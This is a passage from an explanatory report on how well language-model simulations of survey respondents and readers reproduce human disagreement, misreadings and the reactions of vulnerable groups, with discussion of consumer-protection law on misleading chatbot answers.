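These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that simulated answers lose as much spread on questions about a text as on questions about moral opinions, which nobody has established. The second is that most simulated readers understand the text correctly. The equation also has a second solution, 96.3 percent, which would mean that almost all simulated readers misread the text.

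Subtracting a control rate would not correct the estimate, because compression affects the control group too. Suppose 5 percent of people hold the false belief after reading the control text, and the true net rate is 13 points. If simulation preserves 23.9 percent of the variance in both groups, the simulated rates are 3.7 percent in the treatment group and 1.1 percent in the control group, and the net rate is about 2.5 points.

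### The respondent coverage gap

Even if a simulation gets the right percentage for every question, it may not contain anyone who resembles certain real people. For example, a reader who distrusts doctors, trusts supermarkets and takes blood-pressure tablets might be especially likely to misread the salt answer. A simulated panel could have the right number of people with each characteristic but nobody with all three. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) propose a measure of this problem, the *respondent coverage gap*, in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*.

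They treat each person as a list of answers to 100 questions, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For each of 100 real people, they find the closest of 100 simulated people and record the distance. They then take the 95th percentile, the distance that covers all but the 5 percent of real people who are hardest to match. Finally, they divide it by the same figure for real people matched with each other:

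respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of distance to the nearest simulated person / 95th percentile of distance to the nearest other real person

If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.24, the gap is 0.30 / 0.24, or 1.25. A second sample of real people should score about 1, and it did. The researchers calculated the gap for each of hundreds of demographic groups in two American surveys and averaged the results. The table gives the averages for six language models and two statistical baselines.

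| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from human answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The independent draws are crude. For each question, a program picks an answer at random in proportion to how many real people gave it. It ignores the simulated respondent's other answers, so it could easily produce an atheist who prays every day. A *Gaussian copula* is a statistical model that preserves these proportions and also the correlations between answers to each pair of questions.

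The crude baseline of independent draws beat every language model because it is built to match the human percentages. If 18 percent of real people give an answer, about 18 percent of its respondents do too, whereas a language model may almost never produce that answer. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human percentages on each question, all six models beat the independent draws, though none beat the copula. The models therefore combine answers more realistically than independent draws do, but in the main test their errors in the percentages outweighed that advantage.

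The comparison favours the baselines because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same people. Building such a baseline for a new chatbot answer would require first asking people about it, so researchers can use it to judge simulations but not to replace them. Still, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a copula without a language model matched the best simulated respondents.

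Three of the models produced respondents who stayed close to typical people and left unusual ones unmatched. In the election survey, the other three often produced respondents who were unlike anyone in the human sample. Generating more respondents helped only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at this size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00.

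### Testing the proposed causes

Li and colleagues suggest that compression follows from training models to be accurate. If a share *p*₁ of people hold the most common opinion, a model that must guess each person's answer does best by always giving that opinion, which makes it right a share *p*₁ of the time. Scoring simulations on individual accuracy therefore favors those that leave out minority answers. If 18 percent of people misread a text, always giving the correct reading matches 82 percent of them, while assigning the misreading at random to 18 percent of simulated readers matches only about 70 percent.

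The proof is correct but doesn't describe how models first learn from text. In that stage, training scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next word, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best strategy is to give each option its true probability, such as 82 and 18 percent. Always giving the common answer works well in later training, if that training rewards a single preferred response, or when an investigator takes only the model's top answer. Li and colleagues tested only models that had already gone through such training, so their results can't show when the compression began.

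Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested the part of the later training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. They gave three models five demographic facts about each participant in a Taiwanese election survey and the participant's answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the answers to 14 others. They repeated this with versions of the models altered so that they no longer refused requests. The table shows the average standard deviation ratio.

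| Model | As released | Refusal training removed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Removing refusals widened the spread of answers in only one of the three models, and that model also became less accurate. This suggests that refusal training is not a general cause of compression. But the alteration left the rest of the training on preferred answers in place, so that training could still be responsible. A better test would compare each released model with its version from before any of this training.

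Thin descriptions of respondents are another likely cause, and they affect more than language models. Any method that makes its best guess from a limited profile must give the same answer for two people with identical profiles, even if only one of them misread the text. Ku and colleagues also trained a random forest, a conventional statistical method, on other participants in the same survey. Its standard deviation ratio was 0.72, between those of the language models, although it had no refusal training and no conversations with users. A simpler statistical method that used only the five demographic facts had a ratio of 0.38.

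More information about each person may also explain why these language models kept much more spread than GPT-5.4 did in Singapore, where the prompts contained only demographic details. The comparison is weak because the surveys and models also differed. Ku and colleagues also told the models what percentage of the population gave each answer, which may have helped them produce rarer ones. Researchers wouldn't have those percentages for a new chatbot answer until they had measured how people read it.

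### Adding randomness

The most obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, so that the model picks improbable answers more often. For a yes-or-no question, the effect is

odds at temperature *T* = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/*T*)

Suppose a model gives every simulated reader a 2 percent chance of misreading the salt answer, but 18 percent of people misread it. Raising the temperature to about 2.6 brings the simulated rate to 18 percent, but an investigator would have to know the human rate to choose that temperature. It also raises every other 2 percent belief to 18 percent, including one that the text gives no reason to hold, such as that salt substitutes contain sugar. If the model also gave the control text a 2 percent misreading rate, that would rise to 18 percent as well, and the net rate would still be zero.

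Random errors also fall on the wrong readers. In the earlier example, with 200 readers over 75 and 800 younger ones, the text misled 120 of the older readers and 60 of the younger ones. A simulation with random errors at a rate of 18 percent would show 36 older readers and 144 younger ones misled. The total would be right, but a company might conclude that age made no difference and that older readers needed no special warning.

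When Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, each model's coverage gap changed by at most 0.033. Raising the temperature made the simulated respondents more varied but less like any real person, and it did not produce the kinds of people who were missing.

### Verbalized distributions and richer profiles

A verbalized distribution avoids the need to simulate disagreement one person at a time, but it tends to be a little flatter than the human distribution. Liu and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across the options. On the World Values Survey, human answers had an average entropy of 0.77. For the models, entropy was only 0.17 to 0.51 with next-token probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 with verbalized distributions.

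A model that spreads its estimates evenly across the possible answers can look accurate by accident. Liu and colleagues compared one model's verbalized answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions, without telling the model to answer for any of them. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians were almost evenly divided on many questions, so nearly even guesses matched them well. Similarly, a model that assigned 15 to 20 percent to every suspected misreading would look accurate on a text that misled 18 percent of people.

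Richer profiles give a model some basis for predicting who will give a minority answer. Kumagae and Kaneko normally included up to three of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in each prompt. Including all of them reduced the coverage gap for every model on both surveys, though no model did better than the copula. Including earlier answers makes a simulated respondent more consistent, but the model generated those answers, so they added no facts about real people.

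Describing a group in more detail can also change the model's answer for the whole group instead of making its answers more varied. When Li and colleagues described people by sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that it should always be a woman's choice. Adding religion changed the most common answer to allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The researchers point out that combining the answers of many narrow groups can restore variety to a broad one. But accuracy was about 0.5 when they asked GPT-4 to answer as a woman, and fell to 0.35 when they combined its answers for narrower groups of women.

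Other methods have the same problem. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tested a technique that produced more diverse answers than ordinary prompting, but both predicted individuals only slightly better than chance. In Taiwan, Ku and colleagues asked where people stood between independence and unification with China. The answers from gpt-oss were 24 percent more spread out than the human ones and matched only 28 percent of individuals. The random forest's answers were about 30 percent less spread out than the human ones and matched 56 percent.

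### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning a model on real survey answers, which means training it further on them, can teach it which questions people disagree on. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested this on 22 new questions, with the main predictions registered in advance. Without fine-tuning, the simulation ranked the questions well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71) but poorly by how much people disagreed (0.31, not statistically significant). After fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey, the model could identify which questions divided people most, but it still underestimated how much they disagreed.

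It may be harder to teach a model which answers go together. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a study by Moon and colleagues in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey.

If a fine-tuned model ranks texts correctly, a company could still use it to choose which answers to show a human panel first. But a low estimate from the model would not justify skipping the panel.

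## Do simulated readers misread text as people do?

In the few direct tests so far, simulated readers have usually made fewer mistakes than people, and often in different places. People's reading is harder to simulate than their opinions. A survey question about immigration has no right answer, so a model simulating a voter only has to choose a view that such a voter might hold. To simulate a person misreading a text, the model has to misunderstand something it would normally understand easily.

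A person can fail by skipping the sentence about potassium, by forgetting it before the question comes, or by drawing no conclusion from it, never having learned that damaged kidneys clear potassium slowly. A language model told to play a retired bus driver still processes every word of the answer, has the text in its prompt when the question comes, and has learned the facts about kidneys in training.

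### Knowing too much

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, called this problem *hyper-accuracy distortion*. They had language models play the participants in four classic experiments, identifying each only by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson". In one experiment, participants estimate quantities that few people know. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right figure, even for the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). Earlier GPT models did not do this, so the researchers suspected that training models to be more truthful caused the distortion. Later models still show this tendency, as the high quiz scores of Pew's digital twins show.

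Another of the four experiments tested how the models read garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but easy to misread as ungrammatical. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is the verb. Aher and colleagues wrote new sentences that the models could not have memorized, and the larger models still reproduced the human pattern of judging such sentences ungrammatical.

A model can therefore imitate a reading error caused by misleading wording, but it has more trouble imitating ignorance. To simulate how people misread the salt answer, it must do both. The remark about supermarkets suggests that "anyone can use these products safely", but it misleads only readers who don't already know about the kidney risk.

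### Measuring what people learn from a text

The most detailed attempt to build a reader that fails as people do comes from Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*. They wanted to know how much people learn from science news. Readers answer questions about a topic, read a text, and then answer the same questions without looking back. The measure is

knowledge gain = share correct after reading − share correct before

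and a second version allows for how much the readers had left to learn:

normalized gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

If readers go from 20 to 80 percent correct, the gain is 60 points and the normalized gain is 60 / 80, or 0.75.

The researchers tested 30 undergraduates in science and engineering subjects on 30 research topics. Each topic came in three formats: the abstract of a scientific paper, a news article about it and a promotional post or thread from X. The researchers wrote 180 questions, six per topic, of which two were true or false, two were multiple-choice questions about stated facts and two required an inference. Every question offered "I do not know" as an answer. Three groups of ten students rotated through the formats, so ten students read each topic in each format. The average gain was 58.6 points for news articles, 54.0 for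 abstracts and 26.7 for posts. The difference between news articles and abstracts was not statistically significant.

Knowledge gain can be positive even when more people misread a text, because the measure scores a wrong answer the same as "I do not know." Suppose that before reading the salt answer, 20 percent of people correctly say that kidney patients should avoid the product, 10 percent say that anyone can use it, and 70 percent don't know. Afterwards the shares are 30, 50 and 20 percent. Knowledge gain is 10 points, which looks like a modest success, but the share with the false belief has risen from 10 to 50 percent. An investigator looking for misreadings should use the same before-and-after design but track the wrong answers.

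The source of the questions matters too. Soós and colleagues wrote theirs from the abstract, so the questions could cover a fact that a news article had dropped. To test a chatbot's answer in the same way, an investigator would have to write the questions from the full medical guidance, because questions written from the salt answer alone would leave out kidneys.

### A simulated reader that forgets

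Testing every article on people costs too much, so the researchers built a simulator that goes through the same stages as the students. It starts from five types of reader, which they derived from the students' answer patterns rather than from age, sex or education.

| Type of reader | Share of the panel | What the prompt tells the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy abstainer | 8 of 30 | Skim, and choose "I do not know" unless the answer is obvious |
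| Cautious gist reader | 8 of 30 | Keep a vague takeaway and forget names, numbers and qualifiers |
| Average gist reader | 7 of 30 | Often corrupt one key detail, such as missing a "not" |
| Confident guesser | 3 of 30 | Pick fast, favouring strong claims in familiar words |
| Overconfident misreader | 4 of 30 | Commit to a plausible story, swap a detail and ignore caveats |

Before the simulated reader sees the text, the model judges whether the question would be familiar to that reader. If not, the reader answers "I do not know". The reader then reads the text and writes two short versions of what it might remember, with a probability for each. The program picks one of these *memory traces* and removes the article, so the model must answer from the trace alone. The model states a probability for every option, including "I do not know", and the program draws one answer from that distribution.

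Soós and colleagues added these parts one at a time and compared the results with the students' answers before and after reading. They measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over outcomes of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the share of people with a given outcome (correct, incorrect or "I do not know") and Q is the simulated share. The divergence is zero when the two match.

| Simulator | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" | Divergence overall | Divergence by question | Correlation with human gains |
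|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | | | |
| Direct answers | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.95 | 5.10 | −0.06 |
| + reader types | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.90 | 4.98 | −0.04 |
| + memory trace | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 0.07 |
| + "I do not know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.38 | 3.65 | 0.27 |
| + verbalized distribution | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.02 | 1.93 | 0.26 |

Describing the reader did almost nothing by itself. A model told to skim and misremember still answered 90 percent of the questions correctly when it could see the article. Removing the article helped more. The "I do not know" option improved the overall match but cut incorrect answers from 22.4 to 8.5 percent, so simulated readers who had been wrong were now unsure. Pew's twins also tended to choose "not sure" where people chose a false answer. Only the verbalized distribution brought the number of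 wrong answers near the human level, and the simulator still gave about a quarter fewer than people did.

The fall from 4.95 to 0.02 is less impressive than it looks. When people sometimes say "I do not know" and simulated readers never do, Q is zero and the divergence is infinite, so the program has to replace the zero with a tiny number. The published percentages reproduce 4.95 if that number is one in a billion. With one in a thousand, the same direct answers would score about 1.6. The researchers had also tuned the simulator on the students whose answers it had to match, which makes the close overall match less surprising.

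The figures for individual questions are much worse. For the last version in the table, the gap in the share of correct answers still averaged 33 percentage points. Soós and colleagues evidently measured this gap question by question, since the overall shares differ by only 3 points. The divergence by question stayed at 1.93. If the same one-in-a-billion substitute applies, a question scores about 1.7 when a tenth of people give an answer that no simulated reader gives, even if everything else matches. An average of 1.93 could come from a simulator that typically misses a minority answer of about that size, but other errors could also produce it.

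### Right in total, wrong about the text

A simulator that estimates the average rate of false beliefs correctly may still miss a particular misreading. Suppose an investigator tests ten false beliefs that the salt answer might cause. Among people, 28 percent take away the one about kidneys and 3 percent take away each of the other nine, for an average of 5.5 percent. A simulator that estimates 5.5 percent for every belief gets the average right but puts the kidney belief well below the rough legal threshold of 10 percent. A simulator that assigns 28 percent to the belief that salt substitutes contain sugar and 3 percent to each of the others also gets the average right, but it would lead the company to correct the wrong sentence.

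The simulator might still help to choose which texts to test on people, but a correlation of 0.26 makes it a weak guide. Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot answers, and their human and simulated misreading scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.26. If the company tests the 100 answers with the worst simulated scores on a human panel, it will catch about 20 of the 100 that people misread most. Choosing at random would catch about 10. The improvement may be worthwhile when simulation is cheap, but about 80 of the 100 most misread answers would still go out untested.

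Some reader types also have errors built in. Of the 30 simulated readers, 11 (37 percent) are instructed to get a key detail wrong: seven to corrupt one and four to swap one. The panel might therefore misread even a perfectly clear text often enough to pass the rough legal thresholds. Comparing the results with the same panel's results on a control text would remove some of these built-in errors. The remaining errors would be evidence only if the prompts led readers to make the specific mistake this text invites, rather than mistakes in general.

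### Articles chosen with simulated readers

Soós and colleagues next used the simulator to improve science writing. They generated thousands of articles, kept those from which simulated readers learned something, and trained a small language model to write similar ones. People recruited through Prolific then answered questions before and after reading articles by this model or by a strong rival system, for a total of 640 readings across 20 topics.

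The selected approach did slightly better:

- Readers answered 88.1 percent of questions correctly afterwards, compared with 85.5 percent for the rival's articles.
- The normalized gain was 0.777, compared with 0.719 (p = 0.048).
- The plain gain was 45.7 points, compared with 44.6, which was not a significant difference.

In a separate comparison, people preferred the new model's article 87 percent of the time. These results show that the whole procedure produced good articles, but not how much the simulated readers contributed, because only the simulator, not human readers, compared models trained with and without the selection.

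The simulator correctly predicted which system would do better, but this time its simulated readers learned too little. Their normalized gains were 0.378 and 0.330, less than half the human figures. The new participants knew more at the start than the students had (about 42 percent correct, compared with about 21), and the articles were different, so a level of forgetfulness that suited one panel was apparently too high for the next. A company that used such a reader to test its chatbot could find misreadings that no person would make. Agreement by topic was also weak. The researchers recommend using the simulator to filter drafts, not to replace human tests.

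### Simulated patients and real ones

Using a chatbot is more complicated than reading one article, because people also decide what to ask. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated chatbot users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults short accounts of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what kind of care each problem called for and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

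| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full account | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming a condition. Some of the failure began before they read the chatbot's first reply. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out information that the model needed.

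The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 66 to 73 percent of conversations, yet fewer than 34.5 percent of participants named one. So in at least 31 percent of conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the participant's final answer did not include one. Part of the problem was that the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and only 34 percent of these were relevant. Participants' final lists were 38.7 percent relevant, hardly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

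To simulate patients, Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language. It went through each of the ten cases ten times with each chatbot. The simulated patients named relevant conditions far more often than real people did, which is consistent with hyper-accuracy.

The simulated patients also agreed with each other too much. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. If each had an independent 85 percent chance of choosing correctly, all ten would do so only about a fifth of the time. Estimates based on such results would nearly always put the share of people who choose wrongly at 0 or 100 percent, which is an extreme form of variance compression.

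The simulation contained some information about which cases were hard. For the level of care, the slopes relating simulated to human scores were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three chatbots, but only the first was clearly above zero. Most simulated scores were 0 or 100, so a slope of 0.33 means people scored roughly 33 points higher on cases where all simulated patients succeeded than on cases where all failed. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative.

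These results come from one older model with one prompt. A simulator with a memory trace and an "I do not know" option might match human readers more closely, but nobody has reported testing one on these cases. Using a newer model alone may not help, because more medical knowledge makes it harder to simulate a reader who has none.

### What headlines reveal

Headline experiments provide more data, because a news site can show different headlines for the same article to thousands of visitors and count the clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used Upworthy's archive of such experiments to compare two ways of predicting which of two headlines people would click. They either asked a language model or trained it on the clicks from earlier experiments.

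A small model was right on 53.7 percent of 2,892 new pairs of headlines when asked which headline drew more clicks, where guessing would average 50 percent. After training on clicks, it was right on 86.5 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model, was right on 72.1 percent when asked once. The small model wrongly favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers tended to click less. In one pair, both it and Opus chose a headline about Batman that ended in "What gives?", which 0.27 percent of viewers clicked, compared with 1.20 percent for the other headline.

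Clicks measure interest, not understanding, so these results don't show whether anyone misread a headline. They do suggest that a model's answers about readers may reflect a common belief about what readers do rather than their actual behavior. Training a model on misreadings in the same way would require thousands of texts with measured misreading rates, far more than the human experiments on AI answers provide.

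Jung and An also mention that simulated readers overstate the effects of rewritten headlines. The evidence comes from *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026). In their first experiment, Feroz and Kunst used a model to replace emotive words in ten headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC, changing "attack" to "criticism", for example, and showed 176 American Republicans a random mix of original and altered headlines. The new wording had no detectable effect on whether people trusted a headline, thought it told the whole story or were open to its view. Simulated copies of the same 176 people, run on six different models, showed clear effects, which is a worse error than overstating an effect that people also show.

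The difference may arise because people don't notice a single altered word in ordinary reading. They could detect the change when comparing the versions directly: a separate group of conservatives who saw both side by side rated the altered ones slightly less biased, 59.4 compared with 63.1 on a 100-point scale. A simulated reader processes every word and may respond to all of them. A softer verb in a chatbot's answer could therefore look effective in a simulation even if people would overlook it.

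When Feroz and Kunst rewrote the headlines more thoroughly in a second experiment, people did respond. The simulations mostly got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated some of them. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. All six predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political side, but the human data showed no such difference.

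Jung and An also repeat the claim that a panel of personas ranks headlines worse than a single generic reader. The claim comes from *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026), which compared ten demographic personas with a plain prompt on Upworthy headlines. Each method scored every headline 30 times. With one model, the personas picked the winning headline in 39.1 percent of experiments and the generic reader in 54.8 percent. With another, the figures were 42.0 and 61.7 percent. Maiorano describes the work as exploratory because the outcomes had already been examined, and reports that the personas did better on Reddit posts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that simulating readers in more detail gives a better forecast.

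### Asking whether the text misleads

An investigator can also have a model judge the text directly instead of simulating readers. Hyper-accuracy is useful here, because a model trained on information about potassium and kidneys can detect that the warning is missing. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested a similar approach on 2,216 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Five models received each claim with a short description of its context, but without the fact-checkers' evidence. Their task was to identify how the claim misled, if it did, and what a reader would probably conclude from it.

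The scores for the first task are F1 scores, which combine two rates. *Precision* is the share of a model's labels that are right, and *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Omission | Exaggeration | Unsupported inference | Not misleading | Reader's conclusion fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 97% |
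| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 84% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 91% |

Every model had trouble detecting omission, the fault in the salt answer. The best score was 0.46. If precision and recall were equal, that model missed more than half of the omissions, and more than half of its omission labels were wrong. To spot an omission, a reader has to know what was left out, while exaggeration often shows in a claim's wording.

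The scores may underestimate how well a model would judge the salt answer, because the fact missing there is standard medical knowledge, not a detail from a fact-checker's file. A model would also lose marks for labelling an omission as an unsupported inference, even though that label would still alert the investigator. Only 63 of the claims were not misleading, too few to show how often a judge would raise false alarms on a chatbot whose answers are mostly sound, but the low scores on those claims suggest that false alarms could be a problem.

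The last column shows how well models agree with an informed guess about what readers conclude. A model drafted the reference conclusions and human annotators checked them, but no readers were asked, so the models' match rate of at least 84 percent only seems to contradict the rest of the evidence. Yi also recorded a single likely conclusion for each claim, so the data omit any second conclusion that 15 percent of readers might draw.

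Model judges are also poor at predicting what people learn. Soós and colleagues had a model rate 20 articles for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. Its ratings were only weakly related to readers' normalized gains, and every confidence interval included zero. A judge is better suited to proposing false beliefs for a panel to test. A model asked what a hurried reader might wrongly conclude from the salt answer could well identify the danger to kidney patients as something readers might miss, but it would still have to guess whether 2 or 20 percent of them would miss it.

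## Can a model simulate vulnerable or specialised readers?

A language model can easily imitate how a child, a patient or a doctor writes, but reproducing their misreadings is harder. A simulation can sound convincingly like these readers without misunderstanding anything the way they would. The difference matters in law because an answer that misleads few people overall may mislead most members of one group.

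### Whose understanding counts?

Suppose 1,000 people read the salt answer, and 100 of them read English poorly. If the answer misleads 60 of those 100 and 60 of the other 900, it misleads 12 percent of readers overall, but 60 percent of those who read English poorly and under 7 percent of the rest.

Under American law, the 60 percent is the relevant figure if the seller targeted that group. The FTC considers the effect on "a reasonable member of that group", and gives children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples, though there is no fixed list. The rule can also favour the seller. If a company advertises a prescription drug to doctors, the FTC takes account of what doctors know. The significant-minority rule also applies within a targeted group, so a simulation of the group still has to detect significant minorities who read the claim differently.

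The EU rules on unfair commercial practices come from *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005). Their benchmark is the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the benchmark becomes "the average member of the group". A further rule protects people the trader didn't target. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group" who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could have foreseen this. Ondrejová, in *Definition of a particularly vulnerable consumer under Directive 2005/29/EC*, describes this rule as a corrective to the average-consumer standard.

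Under the directive, a text can mislead "even if the information is factually correct", or by omitting something the average consumer needs to know. But the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", and judges decide for themselves what the typical reaction would be, although a national court that finds a statement hard to assess may order a survey or an expert's report. The 12 percent in the example might therefore be enough for an American case but irrelevant to a European one. The 60 percent shows how a poor reader typically reacts, but the word "only" could still be an obstacle because the answer also misled 60 other people.

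On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and keep most of its substance. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new vulnerability test would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which could cover someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis. A law-firm summary, Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), describes the test as covering practices that "primarily" affect vulnerable people. If the final text uses that word instead of "only", it would remove the obstacle in the example. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.

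The audience of a chatbot's answer is less clear. A user who mentions his dialysis has told the chatbot that he is a kidney patient, so a reply tailored to him is arguably directed at that group. Misspelling "pressure" gives a much weaker hint about which group a user belongs to.

Variance compression matters less when the standard is the group's typical reader, because the misreading may be the group's most common answer. A simulation that gave every poor reader that answer would overstate the 60 percent but still flag the problem. But the model would have to predict how the group typically misreads the text.

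### Flattened groups and caricatures

Research suggests that models often don't know specific groups well. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four language models in studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. They found that the models gave a wrong picture of what group members think and left out the differences between them. They also warn that naming an identity in a prompt can essentialize it, as if being blind or being 80 explained everything a person says.

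One likely cause is that much of the text about a group comes from people outside it. Adults write most of the published descriptions of how children think, and people who read poorly seldom write at length about what they misunderstood. The researchers expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same difficulties. The four models they studied are now old, but the more recent digital twins in Pew's study also had larger errors within most groups than overall.

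*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to detect caricature in simulated people's open-ended answers. *Shachi* (2025), which repeated the test, explains the method's two criteria. The *individuation* score tests whether a simulated person's answers can be told apart from those of a default person with no particular identity. The *exaggeration* score measures how far the answers amplify features associated with that identity and topic. A caricature is both recognizable and exaggerated. GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalized groups were highly susceptible to caricature, as were its answers on general, uncontroversial topics.

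Both scores compare simulated answers with other simulated answers, so an investigator can calculate them without recruiting anyone from the group. This makes them a practical way to detect faulty simulations of groups that are hard to reach. For example, if simulated 80-year-olds talk about their grandchildren when asked about potassium, the simulation is faulty. But a good score doesn't show that the simulation is accurate, because a simulated 80-year-old who sounds natural may still notice every warning that real 80-year-olds miss.

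### Imitating the style without the mistakes

An investigator should therefore test the style and the mistakes separately. The figures below, which are invented, compare people who read poorly with simulated poor readers and with simulated readers who have no particular identity.

| After reading the salt answer | People who read poorly | Simulated poor readers | Simulated default readers |
|---|---|---|---|
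| Made spelling mistakes in the reply | 30% | 90% | 2% |
| Believe anyone can use the product safely | 60% | 8% | 5% |
| Believe they can stop their tablets | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Believe salt substitutes contain sugar | 3% | 12% | 2% |

The simulated poor readers write quite differently from the default readers, so their replies alone might suggest that the prompt had worked. But on the belief about safety, they differ from the default readers by only 3 points, when the real difference might be 50. They also hold a false belief about sugar that hardly any real reader takes from the text. The model has added mistakes that fit a general picture of poor readers, but not the mistakes this text tends to cause.

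Soós and colleagues' simulator suggests a better approach, because its reader types came from real students' answers rather than from a label such as "weak student". But it transferred poorly from science undergraduates to adults recruited online, and it would probably do even worse for someone who left school at 12.

### What each audience requires

Suppose a chatbot tells a nine-year-old that a toy robot "will be your best friend and never forget you". She may conclude that it recognizes her face. To reproduce that mistake, a model has to answer as if it were unaware that sellers exaggerate. In a 1964 toy case, the FTC accepted that children are "unqualified by age or experience" to suspect that a claim may be untrue. The simulation must also reflect what children do know, since they may understand a game's virtual coins better than their parents do. A prompt for "a child" is too broad,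 because a six-year-old and a 12-year-old misunderstand different things.

The risk in simulating older adults is exaggerating their confusion. Many people over 75 have taken blood-pressure tablets for decades and read the leaflets, so they may spot the missing warning sooner than a 30-year-old would. Their difficulties are often physical, such as reading small grey type or noticing a warning that has scrolled off a phone's screen. A model that receives the answer as plain text doesn't face these difficulties. Giving it a screenshot would help only if its ability to read the screenshot were also limited.

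People with low literacy may skip an unfamiliar word and guess the sentence's meaning from the words around it, so they could read "Not suitable in renal impairment" as saying that something is suitable. By contrast, people reading in a second language may have plenty of medical knowledge but little English. A Spanish speaker could read "once daily" as eleven a day, because *once* is Spanish for eleven. A model can list such misreadings when asked, but its list doesn't show how many readers would make each one. An investigator could replace words outside a reader's vocabulary with nonsense before giving the text to the model, so that it has to guess too, but it would probably still guess better than the reader.

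Using a language model to code answers can add another error for these groups. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) cites a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which language models coded interviews, and their errors varied with the interviewees' education, gender and refugee status. If a model misclassifies the replies of poorly educated readers more often, it can distort the result even when the readers are real.

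Seriously ill patients may be more vulnerable to harm from a text without being more likely to misread it. A long-term dialysis patient has probably heard about potassium many times and would notice that the salt answer leaves it out, while someone who doesn't yet know they have early kidney disease would not. A simulation that treated all sick people as easily fooled would misjudge the dialysis patient. But hope can affect how even a well-informed patient reads a promised cure. A 1975 FTC case concerned seriously ill people who travelled for an "operation" that didn't exist. According to the complaint, such promises could lead patients to give up conventional treatment.

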